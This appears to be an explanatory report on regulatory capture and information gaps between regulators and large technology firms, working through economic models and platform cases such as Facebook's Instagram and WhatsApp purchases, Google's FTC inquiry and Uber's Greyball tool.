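# Regulatory capture and the information gap between regulators and large AI developers: evidence from earlier platform regulation

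## What is regulatory capture, and how can a gap in information produce it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and lawyers developed the idea by studying American railways, airlines, truckers and public utilities. Critics have since applied it to search engines, social networks and app stores, and more recently to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These newer firms hold nearly all the information officials need to judge them, so some of what looks like capture may start as officials' ignorance.

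Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that goes astray "consistently or repeatedly" through the "intent or action of the industry itself". Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces their definition in full. An agency that errs once, or without industry's help, has failed but has not been captured, although telling the two apart in a real case takes strong evidence. Carpenter and Moss also say that capture varies in degree and in kind. They think the evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulator.

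In the narrow sense, regulatory capture is control of a regulatory agency by the firms it oversees, as when a power company gets the utility commission to approve the price it wants. In the broad sense, it is the influence of special interests on any state intervention, which can include import quotas and tax breaks. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theory and evidence widely but emphasizes utilities, where the narrow sense applies most naturally. The overview *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* cites Dal Bó for the broad reading of regulation as every form of state intervention in the economy, and adds that a more specific meaning is more common. The choice of sense matters for new technologies because firms can shape a statute before any agency exists for them to control.

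Scholars also disagree about how capture happens. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account, in which a few parties with large stakes organise better than many parties with small ones, with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry leads its regulators to think as it does, for instance through lobbying and research funding.

### Stigler's bargain

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have associated him with it ever since.

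Stigler treated regulation as something an industry gets from a political party in return for votes and money. The industry may want a cash subsidy, control over the entry of rivals, power over products that compete with or complement its own, or official help in fixing prices. A subsidy is often the least attractive of these because every new firm in the industry takes a share, so he expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start since its creation in 1938.

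Stigler argued that voters tolerate policies that favor an industry at their expense largely because they lack information. By his figure, oil import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and he thought a direct and informed vote would throw them out. But each voter loses only a little from each such policy, and learning about it takes more effort than the loss is worth. A few refiners gain a great deal and know exactly how much. A representative who refuses them faces a well-funded opponent at the next election and gets little credit from the people he protected.

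Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. If the limits followed economic interests, they should have been higher in states with many farm trucks, long rail hauls (where trucks threatened the railways less) or good roads (which heavy trucks damage less). The results matched these predictions. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter in the limits for six-wheelers. A second test, on the dates at which states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker support, and he conceded that over half of its coefficients were not statistically significant.

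So the article's evidence is weaker than its most famous sentence implies. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, the Chicago economist who extended the theory in the 1970s, has offered a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He allows that a regulation may do good on balance and still favour incumbents, as when the rules that followed the financial crisis aimed to make banks safer but their cost drove many small banks out of the market.

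In Stigler's account, voters are uninformed, but regulators know perfectly well whom they serve. He thought it as pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways as to scold a grocery chain for selling groceries. Later economists dropped the assumption that regulators are fully informed and asked what happens when a firm knows things that the state does not.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

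Economists use the term information asymmetry for cases where a regulated firm knows facts that the regulator needs but cannot easily find out. It takes two forms. A hidden fact is already true, whatever anyone does next, such as the condition of a used car or the health of a person applying for insurance. Hidden conduct is a choice that the other party cannot observe, such as how carefully an insured person drives. For a regulator, whether a chemical causes cancer is a hidden fact, and how hard the manufacturer works to keep it out of the river is hidden conduct.

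An inspector can in principle uncover a hidden fact once and for all, by running a test or reading the right file. Hidden conduct is ongoing, so the regulator has to keep monitoring the firm or else pay and punish it according to results. Regulators usually face both problems at once, which is worse than facing either alone because a firm can pass off a lack of effort as bad luck.

### A legislature, an agency and a firm

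The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built the standard model of capture on that mixture. They published it as Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, and the working paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988), gives the full derivation. The model has three levels. A monopoly, such as a utility, is at the bottom. Congress is at the top, where it sets the firm's payment and wants the best result for society. An agency between them has the time and expertise to study the firm, and Congress depends on its reports.

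The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β represents its technology, which may be good or bad, and e is its managers' effort to cut costs. Congress observes the cost, but only the firm knows β and e. A firm with good technology can therefore make less effort, produce at the same cost as a firm with bad technology, and collect the payment designed for that firm. Economists call the resulting profit an informational rent.

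In a made-up example, good technology lowers a firm's cost by 2 units, and effort e costs the managers e²/2. If Congress pays a firm with bad technology enough to cover an effort of 5, the payment is 12.5. A firm with good technology reaches the same cost with an effort of 3, which costs it 4.5, and keeps the remaining 8 as rent. If Congress asks the badly equipped firm for an effort of only 3, the payment falls to 4.5, the well-equipped firm needs an effort of 1, and its rent drops to 4. A less demanding contract reduces what a well-equipped firm gains by pretending to be badly equipped, but a firm that really is badly equipped wastes more.

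With some fixed probability the agency finds proof of the technology; otherwise it learns nothing. The proof is hard evidence, meaning that the agency can hide it but cannot forge it. Proof that the technology is good wipes out the firm's rent, so the firm will spend up to the whole rent to keep the proof in a drawer. Cash bribes are uncommon, and Laffont and Tirole list subtler currencies: the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendship, a quiet life free of public criticism, and campaign money for the politicians who oversee the agency. Such favours lose value on the way. If the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official the equivalent of one dollar, Congress can keep the official honest with a reward for each proof of

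reward = rent ÷ (1 + λ).

Below that level the firm can outbid Congress, and above it Congress overpays.

In this model no favour ever changes hands, because Congress anticipates the danger and pays the reward, so a search for actual corruption would find none. The threat of it still raises costs and prices. Since the reward rises with the rent, Congress reduces the rent by writing an even softer contract than the information gap alone would call for. The firm also loses, because its rent is smaller than it would be if everyone knew that it could not influence the agency.

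A second result is that influence goes to groups that gain when Congress stays uninformed, because the agency's discretion lies in hiding information from Congress. Consumers who want high output and low prices benefit from disclosure, so they have no reason to press the agency to hide information, however well they organise. Residents harmed by pollution from production benefit when information is hidden, because an uninformed Congress orders less output. In the model, their pressure therefore adds to the firm's rather than offsetting it.

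Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that assuming a benevolent Congress is an oversimplification, since the same interest groups try to influence its members. They also treat the agency's chance of finding proof as fixed, but suggest that its investigation budget might determine that chance. If so, a firm that wants the regulator to remain uninformed could lobby against the budget without trying to influence the agency's officials.

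### A worked example

In a simpler case, the hidden information concerns danger instead of cost. A product has a 0.3 probability of being high-hazard, in which case it does harm of 100. Otherwise it is low-hazard and does harm of 10. A safeguard costs the firm 40 and prevents all the harm. The firm knows which kind of product it has, and the public bears any harm. Expected loss is the average, over many such products, of harm plus the cost of safeguards and any reward to the official.

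| Arrangement | Working | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator knows every product's hazard | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 | 19 |
| No knowledge, safeguard always required | 40 | 40 |
| No knowledge, safeguard never required | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 | 37 |
| Agency proves half of the high hazards and reports them | 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 | 28 |
| Agency finds the same proof and hides it | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 | 37 |
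| Agency reports, for a reward of 20 per proof | 28 + 0.15 × 20 | 31 |

A regulator who knows only how likely a product is to be dangerous has to treat all products alike. Always requiring the safeguard costs 40 per product and never requiring it costs 37 on average, so a conscientious official does not require it. Three in ten products then each cause a harm of 100 that a safeguard costing 40 would have prevented. Ignorance alone produces this lenient rule, without any lobbying or job offers, and it is the rule the maker of a dangerous product would have asked for.

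A regulator's ignorance does not always favour the firm. Once the probability that a product is high-hazard exceeds one third, the same official would require the safeguard on everything. If 40 products in 100 were high-hazard, for example, the average harm without the safeguard would be 46, more than the safeguard's cost of 40. The maker of a low-hazard product would then be paying 40 to prevent harm of 10, and would have good reason to volunteer proof of the low hazard to the agency. The firm with the dangerous product would gain nothing by staying silent. The default rule for products whose hazard is unknown therefore matters a great deal. American drug law sets a strict default by making manufacturers prove that a new drug is safe and effective. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman stressed a drawback of this approach, which is that large established firms carry the burden of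 proof far more easily than small innovators do.

An agency now investigates and finds proof for half of the high-hazard products. If it reports what it finds, the expected loss falls from 37 to 28. If it hides the proof, the legislature again never requires the safeguard, and the loss returns to 37. Each hidden proof saves the firm 40, so the firm will spend up to 40 on concealment. If favours are worth half as much to the official as they cost the firm (λ = 1 in the formula above), the official gets at most 20, and a reward of 20 for each report is enough to prevent concealment. Proof turns up for 15 products out of 100, so the reward costs 3 per product on average and lowers the expected loss by 9.

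Even 3 overstates the cost of the reward. The reward transfers money from taxpayers to an official, and Laffont and Tirole count only the distortion from raising the tax as a loss, which they put at roughly 30 cents per dollar for the United States. The reward therefore costs 0.9. The legislature could also reduce the firm's gain from concealment, as in their model. If the state paid half the price of the safeguard, the firm would save only 20 by concealment, and a reward of 10 would be enough. A flat rule requiring the safeguard on every product would make concealment pointless, because the requirement would no longer depend on the report, but it costs 40 and in this example eliminates the benefit of having an agency.

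Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good rules for fast-moving fields such as AI, and that the largest technology companies will shape whatever rules emerge. He would rather have courts apply general law, such as liability for harm. The example partly supports him. If the firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, the maker of a high-hazard product would install the safeguard, because 40 is less than 100, and the maker of a low-hazard one would pay the 10. The loss would be 19, the same as with full knowledge, and officials would not need to know anything in advance. But the firm spends the 40 only if it expects to pay more than 40 out of every 100 of harm it does, so injured people would have to win, and collect in full, more than two times in five. To win, they must prove what caused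 the harm, and the evidence may be in the firm's own files. Courts therefore still need the missing information, but only after the injury. Dickinson's disagreement with those who want inspection beforehand is largely about how well courts can get that information and whether money can repair the harm.

### Capture without a bargain

The agency in the example does damage only if it is corrupt or corruptible. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, a regulator must spend money to learn about a firm, while the firm offers a less accurate signal for free. The regulator passes the firm's signal upwards and keeps the savings, and the firm earns a higher rent. Both gain because their interests coincide, without any exchange of favours.

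Suppose the agency's own investigation costs 5, so that honest reporting brings the total loss to 33. The firm offers its own test report, which reveals a high hazard one time in ten. If the agency relies on that report, the loss is 0.03 × 40 + 0.27 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 35.2. Society is worse off by 2.2, while the agency has balanced its budget and can truthfully say that it reviewed the test results. It is debatable whether this meets Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the firm acted by supplying the test, but the agency decided to look no further.

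Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described a different route to capture, in which the regulator has far too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses "information capture" to mean control over regulatory decisions that a party gains through the volume and complexity of what it submits. In American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must by law consider all of them. Comments can be any length, and a party that files a thousand pages leaves the agency to do all the work of reading them. Court rulings also encourage participants to submit too much rather than too little. Wagner calls this lack of restraint on submissions "filter failure" and contrasts it with appeal courts, which cap the length of briefs.

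The effect builds up over the life of a rule. Firms with data, engineers and lawyers file detailed technical comments, then follow-up memoranda and petitions. Public interest groups have to read all of this before they can respond, and the more technical the dispute becomes, the harder it is to explain to the donors who fund their work. Some drop out, leaving the agency with one well-informed party, a one-sided record and a credible threat of a lawsuit only from that party's side. Staff who began by believing in the agency's mission may be relieved to accept text that industry has drafted, because it gets the rule finished. Wagner argues that this happens even when officials are determined to resist, and sometimes when no firm set out to manipulate anything.

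The evidence for information capture is disputed. The Environmental Protection Agency issued an estimated 334 rules a year in the late 1980s. When Wagner and colleagues searched for coverage of ninety of its standards for toxic air pollutants over twenty years, they found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15 percent of them. This establishes that most such rules are made out of public sight, which is a condition for information capture, but it doesn't show that capture occurred. The legal scholar Steven Croley doubts that it does. He expects rival groups to correct what a one-sided party leaves out, and found little or no support for the hypothesis. Wagner replies that this correction happens only if a rival can afford to participate until the end. They therefore disagree about who is still taking part when an agency settles the details, an empirical question whose answer may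 differ from rule to rule. Wagner's argument also concerns rulemaking, where the agency has to accept the information it is sent. An investigator who can demand particular documents is better placed, though a company can still respond with a million pages.

Too little information and too much have a similar effect on an official, because in both cases finding the fact that matters takes more resources than the agency has. Wagner lists secrecy, along with bulk and jargon, among the burdens that firms can impose. She also observes that information capture has results similar to those of traditional capture, even though officials have not traded favors for personal gain.

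That resemblance is a serious problem for anyone who judges an agency by its results. In the worked example, the loss is 37 both when the agency hides what it finds and when an honest agency has no budget to look. In each case the legislature sees a report that nothing turned up and a product without a safeguard. Longer observation helps less than one might hope, because even the honest and properly funded agency finds proof for only 15 products in 100 and has nothing to report on the other 85. It would return ten empty reports in a row about one time in five, and twenty in a row about one time in 25. Sidney Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, calls the Deepwater Horizon oil spill a clear case of capture, because the agency abjectly failed to protect the public and the companies had considerable influence over it. He finds it much harder to decide when an agency has merely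 adopted policies that the regulated firms favour, and an observer of the worked example would never see more than that.

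## How much did competition authorities know when they let platforms grow?

An agency's results rarely show whether its officials were captured, deceived or merely uninformed. But for several decisions between 2012 and 2014 that let large platforms grow, a commissioned review, leaked internal memos, a fine and a six-week trial have since revealed much of the information the officials had.

An authority can let a harmful deal through because the company hid a fact, because officials never asked for it, or because the outcome depended on events that nobody could have foreseen. Penalties for false statements discourage companies from hiding facts, and better questions bring out facts that officials overlooked. Neither remedy solves the third problem, and demanding more documents would not solve it either, because they cannot show what a two-year-old company would have become in ten years.

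### Instagram and the questions nobody asked

On 14 August 2012 Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram, then a free app for taking, altering and sharing photographs. Eight days later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, closed its own investigation without action by a vote of 5 to 0 (FTC, 2012). King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook’s Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012) notes that the FTC warned both companies by letter that closing the investigation was not a finding that no violation had occurred.

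The OFT had considered several risks. Facebook had just launched its own photo app, so the deal might remove a competitor, but officials thought other apps competed more closely with Instagram and that photo apps did not appeal much to advertisers. Instagram might also grow into a rival social network, but officials saw no evidence that it was particularly well placed to do so in the short run. Facebook might also stop Instagram's users from posting their pictures on other networks. Officials assumed that people liked Instagram largely because they could post elsewhere, so blocking this would drive them away.

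The Competition and Markets Authority, which replaced the OFT, later hired the economic consultancy Lear to check this reasoning. In *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) asked whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence officials had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time. They separately examined how the market had developed since, using industry data and interviews with the companies and their competitors. This separation guards against hindsight bias, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

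A later review of the OFT's decision on Facebook's purchase of Instagram found weaknesses in its treatment of each possible harm to competition, even judged on the evidence of 2012. People the OFT consulted had disagreed about whether photo apps appealed to advertisers, and the available data showed that Instagram engaged its users well compared with other photo apps and social networks. The OFT assumed that Instagram's popularity depended on users posting to other networks, when it could have investigated how far this was true. The most serious criticism was that officials never analysed what makes advertisers choose one platform over another. Advertisers value people they can reach nowhere else, and they want data that helps them target their advertisements. They also prefer large platforms, partly because buying space on two overlapping ones means showing some people the same advertisement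 too often. The merger could have strengthened Facebook in each of these respects. Officials could have asked advertisers about them in 2012 without access to Facebook's internal documents.

The OFT left a similar gap when it cleared Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze in November 2013. It counted Apple Maps as a strong competitor, although Apple Maps ran only on Apple's phones, which made up 30 to 31 percent of British smartphone sales. Officials did not investigate whether Google could let its maps get worse on Android phones alone. They also considered only the effect on users, who paid nothing, and not the advertising and location data from which such apps earn money. Some deals were not reviewed at all, such as Expedia's purchase of the hotel-comparison site Trivago, also in 2013, which met neither of the British tests for review (turnover and share of supply).

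Evidence of how Facebook viewed Instagram in 2012 did exist, in the company's own files. The FTC now alleges that Facebook had identified both Instagram and WhatsApp as significant competitive threats and bought them for that reason. Argentesi and colleagues suggested that merger investigators should sometimes carry out dawn raids (unannounced searches of company premises) to learn what a young company plans to do and whether the buyer sees it as a threat. Such raids are expensive, and the suggestion implies that questionnaires alone may not uncover this kind of evidence.

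After the takeover, Instagram became a full social network with messaging and advertising. Its British users rose from 14 million in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018. Between 2015 and 2018, Facebook's share of the time British people spent on social networks fell from 86 to 58 percent while Instagram's rose from 4 to 11 percent, so their combined share fell from 90 to 69 percent. The company still earned considerably more advertising revenue per hour of use than its rivals. Argentesi and colleagues thought this might reflect better advertising, market power or both.

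Instagram began selling advertising in Britain only in 2015, three years after British regulators cleared Facebook's purchase of the company. By default, British investigators looked two years ahead when judging some future developments, such as the entry of a new competitor. Even a correct forecast of Instagram's advertising business might therefore have fallen outside the period they considered.

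Whether the clearance did harm depends on what Instagram would have become alone. If it would have grown into a popular network, the merger removed a strong competitor. If it would have stalled, the merger may have helped Facebook compete with Twitter and Snapchat. Instagram's later success does not prove what it would have achieved independently, because that success came partly from the infrastructure and advertising expertise Facebook supplied. Argentesi and colleagues did not choose between these possibilities, and for Waze they said the evidence was insufficient to identify the most likely outcome without the merger.

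### WhatsApp and the false answer

When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission asked whether it could reliably and automatically match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts, which would let it combine data about the same person from both services. Facebook said it could not (Pfeifle, *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*), and the Commission cleared the deal. In August 2016, WhatsApp published new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

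The Commission concluded that matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information*. BetaNews' *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that Facebook gave the wrong information twice, in the merger notification form and in a reply to a later request. This was what economists call hidden information, and an engineer familiar with both systems could probably have confirmed that the matching was possible. Officials relied on the company's word, and the contradiction emerged only after WhatsApp changed its published terms.

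By the European Commission's account, accurate information from Facebook would not have changed its decision to approve the WhatsApp acquisition. Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reported that when the Commission formally accused Facebook in December 2016, it stressed that the approval would stand because it had rested on a variety of factors beyond the linking of accounts. The European Consumer Organisation welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered the approval. The Commission was judging its own earlier decision, which is a reason for some caution. Even so, this, the best-documented case of a company misinforming a merger authority about a platform, is weak evidence that misinformation let the platform grow.

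The €110 million fine was the highest ever for an infringement of this kind in a merger case, but it was about half the legal maximum of 1 percent of annual turnover because Facebook had cooperated. A company that expected a 50 percent chance of being caught lying and fined the maximum of about €220 million would face an expected fine of €110 million. That is small compared with a multibillion-dollar purchase that a truthful answer might delay or block. Nobody has shown that Facebook made such a calculation, and some employees' knowledge does not prove that the people who filled in the form intended to deceive. But a penalty based on turnover, regardless of the deal's value, gives little protection when a company has the most to gain from lying.

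### Google and the forecasts in the FTC's files

The FTC had far more information in its Google inquiry than the merger authorities had. The commissioners authorised compulsory demands for documents in June 2011, and by August 2012 staff had received 9.5 million pages. At a page a minute, one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would need 79 years to read them. Staff said they had reviewed "many thousands" of the two million documents. Even an agency with the power to demand documents can therefore have too few staff to read them, like the rulemaking agencies that Wendy Wagner described.

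The FTC closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The public learned how divided its staff had been in 2021, when Politico published 312 pages of internal memos. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has worked at Google and on Microsoft's rival search engine Bing, compared them in detail. The FTC's lawyers had recommended action against three practices on desktop search:

- Google took content such as reviews from specialised sites like Yelp, and threatened to drop them from its search results if they objected.
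- Its contract terms stopped advertisers from using software that managed campaigns on Google and its competitors together.
- It made exclusive agreements with websites that carried its search service and advertisements.

The lawyers considered a fourth complaint, that Google ranked its own services above those of competitors, a close call and advised against suing over it. In a separate memo, they wanted the agency to sue to block future deals that made Google the exclusive search provider on mobile devices, according to *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), published by the privacy campaign group EPIC.

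The agency's economists recommended closing the case, and several of their judgments about the market have aged badly.

| Economists' view in 2012 | Evidence available then | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile was only about 8 percent of the market and unimportant | The lawyers reported that mobile's share of searches rose from 9.5 to 17.3 percent in 2011, and that Google and Microsoft expected it to overtake desktop | Google soon adopted a "mobile first" strategy |
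| BlackBerry and Windows phones kept the mobile market competitive | During the inquiry BlackBerry's share fell from about 14 to 6 percent, and that of Windows phones from about 6 to 4 percent | Both systems disappeared from the market |
| Yahoo and Bing held a steady 30 percent of searches | Yahoo had handed its search to Bing, on which Microsoft was losing about $2 billion a year | Luu cites estimates of 86 to 90 percent for Google in the United States |
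| Users could change their default search engine in seconds, so defaults mattered little | Google was paying for default status, and the economists apparently did not find out how much | Google paid Apple $1 billion for default status in 2014 |

The FTC could have avoided its errors about mobile search, since the contrary evidence was in its own files. Its error about defaults arose because nobody pursued the question of how much Google paid. One FTC director, who sided with the economists, suggested that somebody check, but the published papers contain no sign that anyone did. The FTC could have compelled Google or Apple to supply the figure. Luu also found no attempt to settle which team was right about mobile. The two directors whose memos Politico published thanked both staffs and leaned towards the economists.

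Google may also have kept some facts from the inquiry. One of its product directors told a senior colleague that, "for obvious reasons", nobody had taken notes at a meeting about the restrictions on advertisers. Google also said it was technically unable to remove Yelp's content from one of its local services without removing Yelp from a section of its search results. The lawyers did not believe this, and by Luu's account an executive later admitted at a hearing that it was untrue and that Google feared what would happen if sites could opt out. In the WhatsApp case, too, a company had said that something it could do was technically impossible.

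There are reasons to soften Luu's scathing verdict on the economists. The leaked memos may not include every discussion inside the agency. The lawyers also made a poor forecast, that online advertising outside search and social media had limited potential for growth, whereas YouTube alone earned $28.8 billion from advertisements in 2021. Courts had dismissed several earlier private suits against Google over similar conduct, so the commissioners could have accepted all of the lawyers' facts and still expected to lose. Luu concedes that Microsoft could have competed much more effectively. Google defends the outcome in *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, quoting the economists as saying that Apple chose Google for its quality and that Microsoft and Yahoo also came preloaded on Apple's browser. However, the Justice Department sued Google over defaults in 2020 and won in 2024.

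### How much could anyone have predicted?

Critics keep citing Facebook's purchase of Instagram because Instagram became enormous, while few people remember the acquisitions that came to nothing. Argentesi and colleagues counted 299 publicly disclosed acquisitions by Amazon, Facebook and Google between 2008 and 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the companies were four years old or younger, and the median age of Facebook's targets was two and a half years. Most complemented the buyer's business, and few competed with it directly. In 2012, an authority would have seen Instagram as one of many young companies with uncertain prospects.

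Suppose, for illustration, that platforms buy 300 young companies, 10 of which would otherwise have become serious competitors, and that an authority's forecasts are right for 80 percent of both these 10 and the rest. It would flag 8 of the 10 future competitors but also 58 of the other 290, so only 12 percent of its 66 warnings would be right. If it had to prove to a court that each flagged company would more likely than not have become a serious competitor, it should lose nearly every time, even though its forecasts are good by ordinary standards.

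Blocking all 66 purchases would stop 58 harmless deals and keep 8 future competitors, so it would still make sense if losing a future competitor did more than about seven times as much harm as needlessly blocking a harmless deal. Argentesi and colleagues give a reason to think this ratio of harms may be high. Because a service with many users attracts more users, digital markets tend towards one or two large firms, and the threat of a newcomer is often the main check on them. The researchers therefore worried that authorities had tried too hard to avoid blocking harmless mergers and too little to avoid clearing harmful ones. But they did not estimate the ratio, and they acknowledged that authorities that accepted more uncertainty might fail to meet the legal standard of proof.

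More information would help authorities in some cases. The purchase price is one clue, because a buyer that pays far more than a young company's current value may expect to gain from a better product or from removing a competitor. Argentesi and colleagues proposed that an unusually high price should prompt a deeper investigation. This would help an authority choose which acquisitions to examine, but the authority would still have to work out which gain the buyer was paying for.

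### The FTC's return to Instagram and WhatsApp

In principle, the FTC could have corrected a bad forecast once the facts were known. At the end of 2020 it sued Facebook, now called Meta, alleging that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had preserved it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, both purchases the FTC had allowed. The FTC's proposed market, services for sharing with friends and family, consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

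Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. His decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), depended on the verb tense of the statute under which the FTC sued, which lets the agency seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg held that the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of judgment. Proof that Meta had been a monopolist in 2012, or even that an old violation was still harming competition, would not have been enough.

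TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, used an algorithm to choose videos for its users, regardless of who had posted them, and Meta copied the format with Reels. By 2025, only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 percent on Instagram, went to content from friends. Boasberg therefore put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps, which left Meta with about 30 percent of users' time. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54 percent, which Boasberg also considered too low, noting that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75 percent. His 2021 and 2022 opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok.

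Boasberg never decided whether the purchases had been anticompetitive or whether Meta used to be a monopolist, so his ruling does not vindicate the decisions of 2012 and 2014. It does show that the warning in the FTC's 2012 letters had little practical effect. An authority reviewing a merger must predict how a young company will develop. If it waits to find out, then under Boasberg's reading it must prove that the buyer is still dominant, and each year of delay gives the market more time to change. Rapid change made the original forecast difficult and later weakened the FTC's case, and Facebook kept Instagram throughout.

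The information gap had not closed by the trial either. Much of the evidence about what users wanted came from Meta's own experiments. In one, Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users and found that the others spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the FTC's appeal, objects that the court gave decisive weight to Meta's experiments on how users divide their time. The judge also had other evidence, including how users responded to two events outside Meta's control, India's ban on TikTok and the 2021 outage of Meta's services.

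The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn, according to Law360's *FTC Must Scale A Slick Wall To Revive Meta Suit* (2026). In its brief that May, the agency argued that the court should have judged Meta's power as of the lawsuit, not the trial, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*. Meta answered in August that present competition from TikTok and YouTube was what counted, and in October the FTC was still pressing the appeal court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). If the FTC won on timing, the court would have to assess Meta's power at the end of 2020. TikTok had been in the United States for two years by then, so the FTC would still have to show that TikTok was outside Meta's market.

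## What happened when authorities asked platforms for the facts?

Facebook's false answer about WhatsApp came to light because the company later changed its published terms. In six other cases between 2010 and 2025, a platform's answer to an authority was also false, incomplete or unavailable, and the facts came out in different ways.

### Street View, Airbnb and TikTok

In 2010, Google's Street View cars were photographing streets and recording the locations of Wi-Fi networks, which help phones work out where they are. German data protection officials asked what exactly the cars collected. On 27 April, Google replied publicly that they recorded the networks' names and hardware identifiers but no "payload data", meaning the content people send over a network. Hamburg's privacy regulator then asked to examine the data. Google checked it before handing anything over, and on 14 May admitted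 that the cars had been storing fragments of content from unencrypted networks. It had gathered about 600 gigabytes in more than 30 countries.

Google called this a mistake caused by experimental code that one engineer had written in 2006. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and found that the engineer had told colleagues about the payload collection and described it in a document he shared with the project team. So the information existed inside Google, though the people who wrote the April statement may not have had it. The FCC took no action over the collection because the engineer refused to testify and it thought the law on unencrypted networks was unclear. In April 2012 it proposed fining Google $25,000 for impeding its inquiry for months, including by declining to search employees' emails. Google disputed this but agreed to pay the fine, which equaled about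 21 seconds of its 2011 revenue.

New York officials wanted to know how many listings on the home-rental site Airbnb belonged to commercial operators, who take flats off the housing market, and how many to residents letting their own homes. On 1 December 2015 Airbnb let outsiders view data on its New York listings, by appointment, at its office. The data, which may have been entirely accurate, showed the site as it was on 17 November. Airbnb stressed that nearly all hosts who let entire homes had only one listing.

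Murray Cox, who runs the monitoring project Inside Airbnb, and the writer Tom Slee had each been copying the public listings from Airbnb's website. In February 2016 they reported that Airbnb had removed more than 1,000 New York listings in the weeks just before the snapshot, mostly from hosts with several listings. Airbnb then told state legislators that it had removed about 1,500 listings that seemed to belong to commercial operators. Critics had been asking it to remove such listings, so the removal was arguably an improvement, but Airbnb had presented the site's state just after the removal as normal. A year earlier, the state's attorney general had obtained several years of booking records by subpoena and concluded that 72 percent of the private rental units in them appeared to break the law.

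In 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU privacy oversight of TikTok, opened an inquiry into the company's transfers of European users' data to China. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that staff in China could view some of the data remotely but that no servers there stored it. In April 2025, TikTok informed the regulator that it had discovered in February that Chinese servers had stored a limited amount of the data, so its earlier evidence was inaccurate. It said it had since deleted the data.

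The regulator fined TikTok €530 million a few weeks later for the transfers and for telling users too little about them, and in July it opened a new inquiry into the storage. TikTok had volunteered a damaging fact that the regulator could hardly have found alone, because Irish officials have no practical way to search servers in China. But TikTok took about two months to disclose it, and the disclosure came near the end of an inquiry that had lasted more than three years.

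### Uber's evasion and Google's missing chats

Unlike the regulators of Street View, Airbnb and TikTok, inspectors trying to catch Uber drivers working without permits did not know what to ask. They did not know that Uber was identifying them, so they had no reason to doubt what the app showed them. In March 2017 the *New York Times*, relying on current and former employees, reported that Uber used a tool called Greyball to recognise likely officials, show them false information about nearby cars and refuse them rides. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who broke its terms of service, and soon barred staff from using it against regulators. The city of Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had tagged the accounts of 16 officials there in December 2014.

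Uber could also cut its offices' computers off from company data while officials were searching the premises. Bloomberg reported this in January 2018. In 2022, Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist, gave journalists more than 124,000 internal files. They counted at least a dozen uses of the tool in several countries. Uber said it had not had such a tool since its chief executive changed in 2017.

Google's lawyers had a duty to preserve relevant records once lawsuits over its app store, search and advertising businesses could be expected. Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours, and Google let each employee decide whether to switch the history on to keep them. In October 2020, Google assured the court in the app store case that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve evidence, but did not mention the chats.

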